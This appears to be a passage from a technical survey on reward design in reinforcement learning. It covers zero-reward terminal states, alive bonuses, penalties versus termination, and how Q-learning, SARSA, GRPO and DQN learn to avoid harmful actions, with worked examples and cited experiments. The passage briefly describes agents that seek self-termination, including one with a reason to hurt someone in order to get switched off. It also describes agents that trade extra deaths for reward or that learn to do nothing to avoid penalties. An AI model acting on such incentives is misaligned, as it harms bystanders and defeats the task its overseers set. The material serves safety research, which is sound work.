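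Neither theorem applies when rewards can be positive or negative. An optimal agent with an action that is certain to be fatal will then take it whenever every alternative has a negative value. A robot that avoids the zero state on a good route may therefore seek it on a bad one, and a designer who tests only the good route won't discover this.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could be useful because an agent designed to end its own existence would do so once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. Nobody would have to specify in advance what level of capability is dangerous. They concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end its existence is a hard design problem. The agent would have a reason to hurt somebody if that were the surest way to get switched off.

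### Alive bonuses

Designers of walking robots often counter this attraction with an alive bonus, a fixed reward for every step on which the robot hasn't fallen, such as the simulated Ant's bonus of 1 for being healthy. Early in training, a robot makes little progress and uses a lot of energy. If it earns 0.1 per step for moving and loses 0.5 for the energy, continuing forever at γ = 0.99 is worth −40, so it does better to fall over at once and get 0. With a bonus of 1, each step is worth 0.6 and continuing forever is worth 60.

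An alive bonus b is the constant c from the table, and it is equivalent to a penalty. Adding b to the reward at every step outside the zero state leads to the same optimal policy as subtracting b only at steps inside it, because the two schemes differ by the same constant at every step. So once a designer adds a bonus, the disagreement over whether a plain zero is enough becomes largely about where to put the zero. The bonus also helps with agents that have little reward to lose, because they receive it even when they are failing at their task.

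Too large a bonus can stop the agent from doing its task. Suppose a robot can stand still safely, or walk and earn 0.2 on each step with a 1% chance of falling. At γ = 0.99 and with no bonus, walking is worth about 10 and standing is worth nothing. With a bonus of 1 per step, walking is worth about 60 and standing is worth 100. Any bonus above about 0.2 makes standing still the best policy. A designer who raises the bonus to prevent harm therefore has to check that doing the task is still worth more than standing still.

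### When ending reward also ends the penalties

The method for walking robots of Chane-Sane and colleagues, which multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ when the robot breaks a rule, brings the sign of the reward into every step. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* applies this method to a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, which has to walk over rough ground in lunar gravity and bring its gripper to a given position. Most such robots have penalties for using power and for jerky movements. If r⁺ is the reward for the task, ψ the power used and λ the weight of the penalty, a violation turns the reward for the step into

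(1−δ)r⁺ − λ(1−δ)ψ

The factor shrinks the penalty as well as the task reward, and if δ is 1, the penalty disappears. The paper objects that this reduces the penalty for wasteful behaviour just when the robot breaks a rule. Waste and rule-breaking tend to occur together, because a joint that exceeds its torque or speed limits also uses more power.

A violation raises the robot's return when the total reward is negative and lowers it when the total is positive. Suppose the task reward is 0.3 and the power penalty is 0.8, so that the robot loses 0.5 on a typical step and its return is −50 at γ = 0.99. A violation with δ = 0.25 multiplies this return by 0.75, raising it to −37.5. A violation with δ = 1 raises it to 0, as in Theorem 8. If the total were +0.5 per step, the same violations would lower the return from 50 to 37.5 or 0, even though they would reduce the penalty by just as much.

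The paper replaces every penalty with a positive reward for the opposite behaviour. Instead of losing λψ, the robot receives a reward proportional to e^(−ψ/μ), which is largest when it uses no power and falls towards 0 as ψ grows. The constant μ is half the nominal peak power of the joints concerned, so the robot receives 37% of the available reward at half of peak power and 14% at peak power. Rewards for smooth movement and stability also lie between 0 and a fixed maximum. No step can therefore have a negative reward, and a violation can only reduce what the robot would otherwise have received.

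Requiring every term to be positive is stricter than necessary. The learning algorithm receives only the sum of the terms, so how the designer divides up that sum doesn't affect the incentives. The constant that Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest adding would also keep the sum from going negative. With positive terms, though, the designer doesn't have to know how large the penalties could become. But the exponential gives nearly the same reward for a large excess as for an enormous one, whereas an ordinary penalty would distinguish them. The positive terms also act partly as an alive bonus, since a robot can earn reward from them by standing still, which uses little power and is smooth and stable.

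In the experiments this didn't keep the robot from its task. On easy ground, the gripper ended up 3.2 cm from its target on average. The robot exceeded the limit on knee torque 0.006% of the time, compared with 14% for a robot trained without the milder rules. However, the paper compares only different sets of rules and doesn't train a robot with ordinary penalties, so the case for positive rewards rests on the argument about signs. The robot still broke its speed limit 12% of the time. The limit was 0.25 metres per second and each run lasted 10 seconds, so a robot that always obeyed would need the whole run to reach the farthest targets, 2.5 metres away. For this rule δ could not exceed 0.25, and reaching the target was worth more than the future reward the robot lost by speeding.

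## How learning algorithms register a zero

At γ = 0.95, the safe action in the running example is worth 20 and the harmful one 10, so the optimal policy avoids the harm. An agent that learns from experience doesn't know these values at first. If it trains with resets and can enter the zero state as often as it needs to, the learning algorithm determines whether it learns to avoid the harm and how often it does the harm before then.

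### Q-learning with estimates that start at zero

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After each step, it corrects the estimate for the action just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Here max Q(s′, ·) is the highest estimate in the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target, r + γ max Q(s′, ·). For an action that leads to the zero state, the target is just r.

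If the harmful action gives zero reward and all estimates start at 0, a common choice, then taking that action changes no estimate, because the target and the current estimate are both 0. The agent loses all further reward in that episode, but after the reset it is just as likely to take the harmful action again. It can start to avoid that action only when the estimate for another action rises. Here one safe trial is enough, since at α = 0.1 it raises the safe action's estimate to 0.1. If the agent breaks ties at random, it takes the harmful action once on average before its first safe trial. That average rises to 19 if the program breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, the harmful action is listed first, and the agent acts at random 10% of the time.

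The wait can be much longer if safe behaviour is rewarded only at the end of a task. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) describes a 1993 analysis of this case by Koenig and Simmons. If the only reward is at the goal, an agent whose estimates start at 0 wanders at random until it reaches the goal, and the learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states. If each step instead gives a reward of -1, the learning time grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Trying an action lowers its estimate below those of untried actions, so the agent explores systematically. But step penalties can also make a zero state attractive, as they did for the stuck delivery robot.

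Sowerby and colleagues also used an optimizer to set rewards between −1 and 1 for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava. It maximized the gap in value between the best action and the next best, and favoured rewards that give the right policy even with a short horizon. It could have given the lava a reward of 0 but set it to −1, the lowest allowed, with −0.0223 per step and 0.6119 for the goal. Over 100,000 steps, Q-learning preferred the correct action 88,364 times with these rewards and 83,666 times with the grid's original ones, which also gave −1 for lava. The experiment didn't test lava with a reward of 0.

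### The cost of overtaking a harmful estimate

In the running example, the harmful action gives a reward of 10, so its estimated value rises towards 10 each time the agent takes it, first to 1, then to 1.9, then to 2.71. The zero state keeps the estimate from rising above 10 but doesn't slow its rise.

Suppose the harmful estimate has reached 10 while the safe one is still at 0. The learning rate is 0.1, and the agent returns to s after each harmful trial. On 10% of steps it picks one of the two actions at random, so it takes the safe action, which has the lower estimate, on 5% of steps. The target for a safe trial is 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5, because Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the action with the highest estimate next, which is currently the harmful one. After n safe trials, the safe estimate is

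10.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The safe action's estimated value passes 10 on the 29th trial of that action. The agent takes the harmful action 19 times for every safe trial, so on average it causes the harm 29 × 19 = 551 times before it starts to prefer the safe action.

The table shows how the number depends on the settings.

| Change to the settings | Safe trials needed | Expected harmful trials |
|---|---|---|
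| None | 29 | 551 |
| γ = 0.99 | 24 | 456 |
| γ = 0.91 | 44 | 836 |
| Learning rate of 0.5 | 5 | 95 |
| 50% random exploration | 29 | 87 |

The optimal policy is the same in every row. Exploring more makes that policy easier to learn, but an agent that keeps exploring at a rate of 50% will keep taking the harmful action on 25% of its steps, compared with 5% at an exploration rate of 10%.

The outcome also depends on chance. If the agent's first action happens to be safe, it prefers that action at first, and the safe estimate climbs slowly towards 20. But a single harmful trial puts the harmful estimate at 1, which the safe estimate takes 11 trials to reach. There is a 40% chance that the agent randomly chooses the harmful action before then, in which case it switches to that action and probably still faces the long wait.

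Adding a penalty of 15 for entering the zero state gives the harmful action a net reward of −5. After one trial, its estimated value falls from 0 to −0.5, and the agent immediately prefers the safe action. Withholding the reward of 10 on the fatal step works almost as well because the harmful action's estimate then stays at 0. At γ = 0.95, avoidance is optimal without either measure, but either would prevent several hundred harmful acts while the agent learns.

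### Optimistic starting values

Starting both estimates at 20 gives nearly the same benefit with no penalty. The target for the safe action is then 1 + 0.95 × 20 = 20, so its estimate doesn't move. The first harmful trial gives a reward of 10 and nothing afterward, which is 10 less than the estimate. This lowers the harmful estimate from 20 to 19, and the agent prefers the safe action from then on. If the estimates had started at zero, the same trial would have registered as a gain of 10.

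A designer who doesn't know the right starting estimate can set it too high and add only a moderate number of harmful trials. If both estimates start at 100, the harmful action's estimate falls below 20 after at most 21 trials of that action, while the safe action's estimate never falls that low. Step penalties speed up exploration for the same reason, since a starting estimate of 0 is optimistic when every reward is negative.

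But optimism makes an agent try everything. An untried action keeps its high starting estimate, so an agent facing a thousand different fatal actions will tend to take each of them at least once. An agent that starts from 0 and soon finds a good safe action may never try most of the fatal ones. Optimism therefore suits a simulator better than a single life, where the destruction theorems are already a reason to avoid such thorough exploration.

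### Mistaking an ending for an interruption

Q-learning's target includes the algorithm's estimate of the next state's value, a practice called bootstrapping. If the program wrongly treats entry into the zero state as a truncation, it leaves that estimate in the target instead of replacing it with 0.

Mistakenly adding the final state's discounted estimate to the target is harmless if all the estimates in the table start at 0, because the agent never acts in the final state and the estimates there stay at 0. If they start at 20, however, they stay at 20, and the target for the harmful action becomes 10 + 0.95 × 20 = 29. The safe action's estimate can then reach only 1 + 0.95 × 29 = 28.55, so the agent prefers the harmful action however long it trains.

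The result is worse if the simulator resets itself immediately and the program treats the first state of the new episode as the next state of the old one, which in effect removes the zero state from the task. The harmful action then seems to give a reward of 10 and lead back to s, which makes it worth 200, compared with 191 for one safe action followed by harmful ones.

A neural network can produce a similar error without optimistic starting values. The network is never trained on the final state, so its estimate there depends on how much that state resembles others. A robot that has just tipped over may look much like one leaning into a turn. In the running example, any estimate above about 10.5 for the final state makes the harmful action look better than the safe one.

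The opposite mistake is to treat a time limit as death. If runs last ten steps and the agent doesn't observe the time, one safe step in ten has a target of 1 instead of 1 + 0.95 × V, where V is the value of s under the safe policy. The estimate of V then settles at 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about 6.9. The harmful action is still worth 10, so the agent prefers it, although it would value the safe action at 20 if the program handled the time limit correctly.

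### Counting the agent's own slips

Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value using the highest estimate in the next state, so it learns what the action would be worth if the agent never explored again. SARSA, a closely related algorithm, instead uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes there, so its estimates include the consequences of any random exploration.

Accounting for exploration hardly matters in the running example. With 10% exploration, the safe action is worth 15.1 instead of 20, because the agent will eventually take the harmful action while exploring, but this is still more than the harmful action's value of 10. Expected SARSA, which averages over the agent's possible next actions, needs 30 trials of the safe action before its estimate overtakes that of the harmful one, one more than Q-learning.

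The two algorithms can favor different routes when random moves are more dangerous on one of them. Suppose a delivery robot can take a road or a path along the edge of a playground. The road gives a reward of 1 per step, and random moves there do no harm. The path gives 1.5 per step, but on 5% of steps the robot swerves at random, hits somebody, gets no reward for that step and enters the zero state. At γ = 0.95, Q-learning values the path at 30 and the road at 20, because its estimates leave out future random swerves. SARSA's estimates include them, so it values the path at only 14.6 and the robot takes the road. During training, the Q-learning robot hits somebody about once every 20 steps on the path.

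Q-learning's estimate is correct for a robot that stops exploring after training, and SARSA's is correct for one that keeps exploring. Without exploration, the path is harmless and earns more reward, so Q-learning has found the better policy, but the robot hit people in the playground while learning it. If exploration declines until the chance of a swerve is below 2.4% per step, SARSA also learns to take the path, although at that rate the robot still hits somebody about every 40 steps.

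Ameloot (2016), in *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, objects to learning from average rewards when the aim is to avoid harm. In his example, action a always gives a reward of 1, while action b alternates between 5 for 800 uses and −10 for the next 800. Action b averages −2.5, so a is better. But with a fixed learning rate of 0.25, Q-learning gives only 0.3% of the weight to anything more than 20 trials old. With his discount factor of 0.5, the estimate for b swings between about 10 and −9, and the agent never settles on a.

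Ameloot's alternative, A-learning, has no rewards. The first time an action brings an "aversive signal", the agent rules it out permanently. If it has ruled out every action in some situation, it also rules out the actions that lead there, so it learns to avoid irrecoverable states. In the example, it drops b after the first −10. Because it never reconsiders an action, the agent can't relapse, but one accident in a million trials is enough to rule out an otherwise useful action. A-learning also needs an explicit signal of harm. It can't learn from an absence of reward, because it has no record of reward to compare it with.

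### A return of zero in policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The simplest version runs the current policy, then changes its parameters to make the actions it took more likely, in proportion to the return that followed. A return of 0 makes this change 0, so a run that goes straight to an absorbing zero-reward state, with no reward on the way, leaves the policy unchanged.

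A baseline is a typical return that the algorithm subtracts before making the adjustment. With a baseline of 0.5, a return of 1 becomes +0.5 and a return of 0 becomes −0.5, so the algorithm now makes the actions in the fatal run less likely. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that a baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average adjustment unchanged and only reduces noise.

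A baseline can turn a zero return into a negative signal without changing the average update. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between a safe action with return 1 and a harmful one with return 0. In the usual parametrization, a single number measures the preference for the safe action. Without a baseline, a safe run raises that number by 0.5 and a harmful run leaves it unchanged, for an average increase of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, the average return, both kinds of run raise it by 0.25. Without a baseline, the harmful action becomes less likely only when safe runs make the safe action more likely, and a policy that nearly always does the harm produces few safe runs.

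In the running example, a safe run returns 20 and a harmful run returns 10, so without a baseline each harmful run makes the harm more likely. The policy shifts toward safe actions on average only because safe runs are weighted twice as heavily. Subtracting a baseline of 15 changes the returns to +5 for safe runs and −5 for harmful ones.

### Eight runs and one zero

Developers often train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses the mean score of a group of runs on the same task as its baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each run's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation to get the run's advantage. GRPO then makes runs with positive advantages more likely and runs with negative advantages less likely.

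If k of G runs score 1 and the rest score 0, the formulas of Bay and Yearick give an advantage of √((G−k)/k) to each success and −√(k/(G−k)) to each failure. With seven successes and one zero, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each success gets +0.38 and the zero gets −2.65, so the bad run receives as much weight as the seven good ones together. If the model breaks a rule in that run and scores 0 for it, GRPO strongly discourages the run even though the reward includes no explicit penalty.

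If all eight runs score 0, their mean is also 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Every advantage is also 0 if all eight score 1.

In GRPO, the size of a penalty doesn't matter in a group with only two different scores. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) scores failures −1 instead of 0 and arrives at the same formula for successes. Scoring the one bad run −100 would still give advantages of +0.38 for the successes and −2.65 for the bad run, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. Choosing between a zero and a penalty therefore has no effect on such a group, though it decides the optimal policy in many of the earlier examples. The choice does matter in Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division, where a score of −100 gives the bad run an advantage of −88.4.

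Groups with identical scores are common. Bay and Yearick estimate from the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 28–45% when training models of five sizes. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged 800 groups of four in one training run and found that 69% had identical scores, most of them because every answer was wrong.

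Nie and colleagues replace the group's mean with a fixed reference, so that a correct answer always gets +1 and a wrong one −1. When every answer in a group scores zero, training then makes all of them less likely. With groups of four, their model solved 73.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28.4% for the group-relative version and 25.5% before training. With groups of eight, their version solved 85.8% and the group-relative version 81.7%, so most of the latter's shortfall came from the small groups.

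He et al. keep the group comparison but add made-up scores to unanimous groups when there are too many of them. When slightly more than half of the groups are unanimous, their formula adds six small positive scores to a group of eight zeros, which gives each real run an advantage of about −0.73. The method improved accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points. In these mathematics experiments a zero means a wrong answer, and the researchers want to make all wrong answers less likely. If one of the eight zeros came from a harmful act and the others from honest failures, both remedies would penalize all eight equally.

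Rare harm causes a different problem because most groups give no signal against it. If a model does harm in one run out of 1,000 and succeeds in the others, only 0.8% of its groups of eight contain a harmful run, though those groups give a strong signal. Once the model stops doing the harm in training, new groups give no signal against it.

### Harm that looks like ordinary failure

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) considers agents that act for people in the real world, for example by phoning a bank. If only the final outcome is scored, an agent that fails politely can get the same 0 as one that fails after calling somebody who had asked not to be contacted, and the algorithm then treats them the same.

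One method adds a separate penalty for each forbidden action, which a fixed set of rules detects. Researchers tested it on a benchmark in which a small language model issues real shell commands, some of which destroy data. Across five training runs, the model committed 0.66 violations per episode with the penalty and 3.71 when rewarded only for the outcome. It succeeded at about 10% of the tasks with the penalty and 12% without, a difference within the variation between runs. With so few successes, most groups would have contained only zeros, and the penalty gave the algorithm differences to learn from. The model also remained active, issuing about 13 productive commands per episode with the penalty and 4 without.

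Without an outcome reward, however, the penalty reduced task success to zero in every run, because the surest way to avoid forbidden actions is to do nothing. Li and Shi therefore recommend keeping the outcome reward as the main incentive and penalizing specific bad actions, but never a lack of progress. They also reward the corresponding good action, such as checking a caller's identity first, and show the model a few examples of it early on.

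Adding a third score for harm again raises the question of how large the penalty should be. Suppose that in a group of eight runs, six succeed and score 1, one fails harmlessly and scores 0, and one does harm. If the harmful run also scores 0, both failures get an advantage of −1.73. If it scores −1, the harmless failure gets −0.90 and the harmful run gets −2.33. If it scores −10, the group's mean falls to −0.5 and the harmless failure gets +0.14, so the algorithm makes harmless failure more likely. *CoRPO* (2025) identifies this as a general fault of using group averages, since any failed run that scores above its group's average gets a positive advantage. Li and Shi normalize the outcome scores and the penalties separately so that neither dominates the other.

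A zero also doesn't show how bad a violation was. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) rejects multiplying the reward by 0 after a violation partly because two violations would then count no more than one. Its agent estimates reward and violations separately. It first finds the actions with the fewest expected violations, then uses reward to choose among them. No reward can then outweigh a violation, and an ordinary failure doesn't change the violation estimates. The drawback is that the agent will give up any amount of reward to avoid even a slightly higher expected number of violations.

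*AUDITPLAN* (2026) uses a graded reward in which a zero can favor unsafe answers. A language model first writes a plan that identifies the threat in a request, then answers. After a correct plan, a safe answer scores 2 and an unsafe answer scores −2. After a wrong plan, a safe answer scores −0.5, to keep the model from refusing everything without identifying the threat, but an unsafe answer scores 0. On this part of the reward alone, a model that has written a wrong plan therefore scores higher by answering unsafely. The full reward also includes a separate safety term, which can reverse this order if its weight is large enough.

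*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) uses no scores in one of its two training methods. The model attempts each task several times, and a program checks whether it made any tool calls that a policy forbids. The researchers then train the model to imitate only the runs that succeeded without a violation. A run with a violation has no direct effect on the model, just like a return of 0 without a baseline. The other method uses pairs of runs on the same task and trains the model to prefer the one without violations, which makes the run with violations less likely.

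### Forgetting a danger that has become rare

A table of estimates keeps what it has learned about a fatal action until the agent tries that action again, but a neural network's estimate can change in the meantime because every update alters weights shared across states. Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, showed how this affected the deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning that had recently learned to play Atari games.

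A DQN trains on random samples from a store of past experiences. As the agent learns to avoid a danger, that danger disappears from its recent experience. If the store holds the last million steps and the agent now dies once every 100,000 steps, the store contains about ten deaths. A random sample of 32 steps then includes a death only about once in 3,000 such samples. If the agent survives for a million steps, the store contains no deaths, and the network's estimates can drift uncorrected until the agent dies again.

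Lipton and colleagues designed a simple task, Adventure Seeker, to show this. A player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by about 0.01 per step. The reward at each step equals the position, so higher positions earn more, but a player who moves past either end falls, and the episode ends. The player should move right when below some height and left when above it. The DQN quickly found a policy close to this one, later collapsed into always going right, recovered, and collapsed again. The death rate levelled off and didn't fall with further training.

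They found the same pattern in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced on a cart. A DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times. Both tasks directly test a zero state because the only punishment for failure is the end of reward. The optimal policy avoids failure in both, and the DQN learned to avoid it but couldn't retain what it had learned. A variant of SARSA didn't solve the problem either.

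Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues argue in a later version of their paper, *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), that a large negative reward wouldn't help, because it disappears from the store of past experiences along with the death it belongs to. They give no measurements to support this, and a larger penalty might well delay the relapse. They also tried sampling the stored deaths more often than other experiences, but this brought no improvement.

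Their remedy is a second network that predicts the probability F(s) that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. It trains on two separate stores, one of safe states and one of states that came shortly before a catastrophe, and the dangerous ones are never thrown away. The DQN's target for an ordinary step becomes

r + max Q(s′, ·) − λF(s′)

where λ sets the strength of this "intrinsic fear". (The formula leaves out the discount factor.) It is in effect a penalty that the agent learns from its own deaths and that takes effect some steps before the next one.

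On Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, the successful ones survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred failures. Others kept failing when the network flagged danger only in the last five moves before the pole fell, too late for the agent to save it. Lipton and colleagues got better results with a window of 20 steps.

The later version also bounds how much reward the agent can lose because of the fear. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in states that the network marks as dangerous, the fearful agent's average reward is at most λε below the best possible. With the λ of 40 that Lipton and colleagues used on Adventure Seeker, an ε of 1% allows a loss of 0.4 out of a maximum of 1, so the guarantee is weak unless the best policy very rarely enters those states. On the Atari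 game *Seaquest*, agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward than the plain DQN but lost lives at a similar rate. The researchers suspect that the agents found a way of playing in which the extra points outweighed the extra deaths.

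## Experiments in which breaking a rule ends all reward

Lipton and colleagues found that a DQN kept failing when the only punishment was the end of reward, but they didn't measure whether a fixed penalty would have helped. A direct test would train one algorithm on one task many times and change only the value of the terminal state. Thomas and colleagues ran nearly this test with four simulated robots.

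### The same algorithm with and without a penalty

The Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO) algorithm learns to predict how the robot moves and trains on its own predictions, up to 10 steps at a time. About 10% of the steps it learns from come from the simulator. When a step leads to a violation, the algorithm values everything afterwards at −C/(1−γ), with C calculated from Lemma 3.1. The baseline, an existing algorithm called MBPO, is equivalent to SMBPO with C = 0, so a violation in MBPO leads to an absorbing state with zero reward.

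These terminal values can differ greatly. If the robot's rewards so far have ranged from −1 to 5, the formula gives a C of about 1.6 with the paper's settings, which makes a violation worth −163 instead of 0.

The episode ends with a violation if the one-legged Hopper, four-legged Ant or two-legged Humanoid falls over, or if HalfCheetah's head touches the ground. Each robot earns reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for strong actions. Thomas and colleagues removed the usual alive bonus because it would have built the safety goal into the task reward, but they added a second baseline, MBPO+bonus, that restores it. They ran every algorithm five times on each task.

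MBPO learned efficiently but committed more violations than SMBPO. When the researchers set C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations. They plot these results as curves without giving counts and don't discuss how MBPO+bonus did.

MBPO+bonus matters because an alive bonus of b leads to the same optimal policy as setting C to b. Sun and colleagues give the standard bonus as 1,000 for a full Hopper run and 5,000 for a full Humanoid run, or 1 and 5 per step over 1,000 steps. If MBPO+bonus still committed many more violations than SMBPO with a similar C, the difference would have to come from how the algorithm learns, because the incentives would be the same.

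The higher violation count of plain MBPO has two possible explanations. Falling may sometimes have been the best policy with C = 0, for instance if a dive forward brought a burst of speed. Or staying upright may already have been the best policy, and the penalty only helped the robot learn it sooner. The curves show violations accumulated since the start of training, so both explanations fit them. At every ordinary step, the underlying algorithm also adds a term to the reward that favours unpredictable actions. This term disappears once the robot falls, so the difference in reward between continuing and falling is slightly more or less than the task reward.

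SMBPO also matched or beat four model-free safety methods with a fraction of their violations. That comparison is weaker evidence about penalties, since SMBPO can learn from simulated falls.

### Lava and collisions

Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared fixed penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid. The agent has to walk around a wall to a goal without entering lava. The goal gives a reward of 1, each step gives −0.1, and a random action replaces the agent's choice 25% of the time. The agent used Q-learning for 10,000 episodes, with initial estimates of 0 and 10% random exploration. The researchers averaged the results of 70 runs.

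With small penalties, the agent learned policies that ended episodes early in the lava, and large penalties slowed learning. The penalty the agent estimated from its own value function gave a good balance between failures and learning time.

A penalty of 0 is a poor deterrent in this grid because the agent can earn so little by avoiding the lava. Without slips or discounting, a route of n steps to the goal has a return of 1 − 0.1n, so a six-step route is worth only 0.4, and any route of more than ten steps is worth less than stepping into the lava. The experiment therefore confirms that a zero-reward state fails to deter when continuing is worth little, but it doesn't test a task in which the agent could still earn a lot of reward.

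The researchers also varied how often the agent slipped. When it never slipped, a relatively small learned penalty consistently kept failures to a minimum. When it slipped on half of its steps, it learned a larger penalty but failed more often, because it starts next to the lava and sometimes slips into it no matter what it does.

Their larger experiment used Safety Gym, a collection of simulated navigation tasks. A simple robot drives to a goal among hazards. The goal moves each time the robot reaches it, so the robot can keep earning reward for up to 1,000 steps. Hitting a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. The baselines were TRPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and two methods that also try to keep the number of collisions within a limit, which the researchers set to 0. They ran each algorithm ten times.

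All three baselines earned high returns but collided often. Their episodes were short, which suggests they learned to collect reward quickly at high risk. Replacing the −1 with a penalty that TRPO estimated as it learned reduced the failure rate dramatically. The robot still learned to reach its goals, though its return was lower, partly because driving straight towards the goal earns more reward.

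Plain TRPO and the modified version differ only in the reward for a collision, so comparing them isolates the effect of that reward. The result is also harder to explain away than the grid result, because the robot had many more goals to lose. But it fits the earlier calculation that a zero-reward state does little to deter small, repeated risks, and a penalty of 1 adds little deterrence if the expected future reward is much greater than 1.

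In a simpler task with one large hazard, the researchers ran the modified TRPO five times at each of several slip rates. Slips made little difference to its failures or returns.

### Stopping at the first violation

Sun and colleagues ended the episode at the first violation, but they also gave a termination reward of −10 in their mazes and −1 in their other tasks. Their main results therefore concern termination with a penalty, though many people would simply call the method early termination.

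In the mazes, an agent has 32 steps to reach a target without touching lava. Their agent succeeded in 10 of 10 cases on an easy version and 8 of 10 on a hard one. TD3, the algorithm it builds on, succeeded in 2 cases on each. A method that constrains every policy update succeeded in 4 cases on the easy version and 0 on the hard one, and a method that adjusts a penalty during training succeeded in 3 and 1.

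This result is only partly due to termination. An agent whose episodes end at the lava sees only a small part of the maze, so Sun and colleagues added a network that summarizes the last few steps and helps the agent generalize to places it has rarely visited. In a separate test where every episode started from the same point, TD3 with this network did much better than plain TD3.

The researchers also tested three tasks that allow a limited number of violations. A simulated point robot is allowed 25 per episode, a car is allowed 50, and a robot that collects apples may hit an average of one bomb every ten games. They ignored these allowances and ended each episode at the first violation. Their agent reached the best final combination of high reward and few violations on all three tasks. On a car navigation task, it also did better than a version that was told how much of its allowance and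 time remained.

A strict rule can also make a task impossible. Sun and colleagues describe an agent that starts inside a ring of forbidden ground and is allowed to cross it once. If the first crossing ends the episode, the agent never learns what to do outside.

They varied the termination reward on the same three tasks. Lower values led to fewer violations and slightly lower returns, both for plain TD3 and for their own version. This agrees with the results of Thomas and colleagues, although the evidence in both cases consists of curves.

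Termination can also help an agent learn the task. With the alive bonus removed during training, both algorithms learned to make Hopper, Walker and Humanoid walk if a fall ended the episode, but neither did if the episode continued. Without termination, a robot that falls early in training spends the rest of a long episode on the floor, where it learns little about walking.

Sun and colleagues say their method solves the problem of violations during training. That is reasonable for tasks with an allowance, since an episode that stops at the first violation can't reach the limit of 25, but it isn't true of the mazes, where the agent has already touched the lava when the episode stops early. Shorter episodes also mean more episodes in the same number of steps. In 100,000 steps, an agent can complete 3,125 episodes of 32 steps, but if it hits lava after 10 steps each time, it goes through 10,000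 episodes and commits 10,000 violations.

### When every step breaks a rule

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested all-or-nothing termination on a simulated Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, and it failed completely. The robot had to follow speed commands on flat ground while obeying more than 60 limits, including limits on torque, joint speed, contact forces and posture. They trained each method four times and measured the share of time that any joint exceeded its torque limit.

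| Method | Return | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends all reward | 0 | not applicable |
| Graded by severity, with every cap at 1 | 0 | not applicable |
| N-P3O, a penalty method | 593.2 ± 49.5 | 8% ± 1% |
| CaT | 682.9 ± 5.8 | 0.5% ± 0.3% |

The method in the first row gives no reward for the step that breaks a rule or for any later step, so it is a plain zero state with the strongest possible deterrent. Yet the robot never learned to walk. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some rule, which cuts off all feedback. If a robot moving at random had a 5% chance of breaking each of 60 rules, independently of the others, it would obey them all on fewer than one step in 20. Nearly every run would then return about 0, and the algorithm couldn't distinguish better runs from worse ones, just as GRPO can't learn from eight zeros.

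A fixed penalty might not have solved this, because if every run broke a rule on its first step and ended with −1, all the returns would again be equal.

The failure supports the objection that ending all reward at any violation gives the robot no signal to guide it back to permitted behaviour. Chane-Sane and colleagues add that this approach can be too conservative and impair exploration. CaT avoids these problems by taking away more reward for larger violations.

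The second row of the table shows that grading by severity alone isn't enough. That version also took away less reward for smaller violations, but breaking any rule as badly as the worst recent violations could still end all reward. CaT kept that maximum only for collisions and excessive forces on the feet, with much lower caps for everything else.

CaT also broke the torque limit far less often than N-P3O. But the researchers wrote their own version of N-P3O, and it struggled to learn until they moved two of the rules into the reward. They suspect that CaT learns faster because it combines rewards and rules in a single objective. The comparison shows that graded termination can beat one penalty method, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

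The researchers then ran the trained controllers on a real Solo-12 robot, which had to cross stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body, with 40 attempts per obstacle for each method. With CaT, the robot succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. But it often would not climb the stairs sideways, and succeeded in only 42.5% of sideways attempts.

In another version, failing to follow the speed command counted as a violation. This robot climbed the stairs sideways in 85% of attempts and succeeded in 90.6% overall, but it exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time. The robot could no longer avoid violations by standing still, and the researchers suspect this led it to explore more dangerous behaviour during training.

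More rules did not always make the robot safer either. On rough ground, CaT normally switches off its rules about walking style. When they stayed on everywhere, the robot succeeded in only 34.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 3.7% of the time. One of these rules requires the body to stay level, which the robot can't do while climbing onto the platform.

### Graded termination in other tasks

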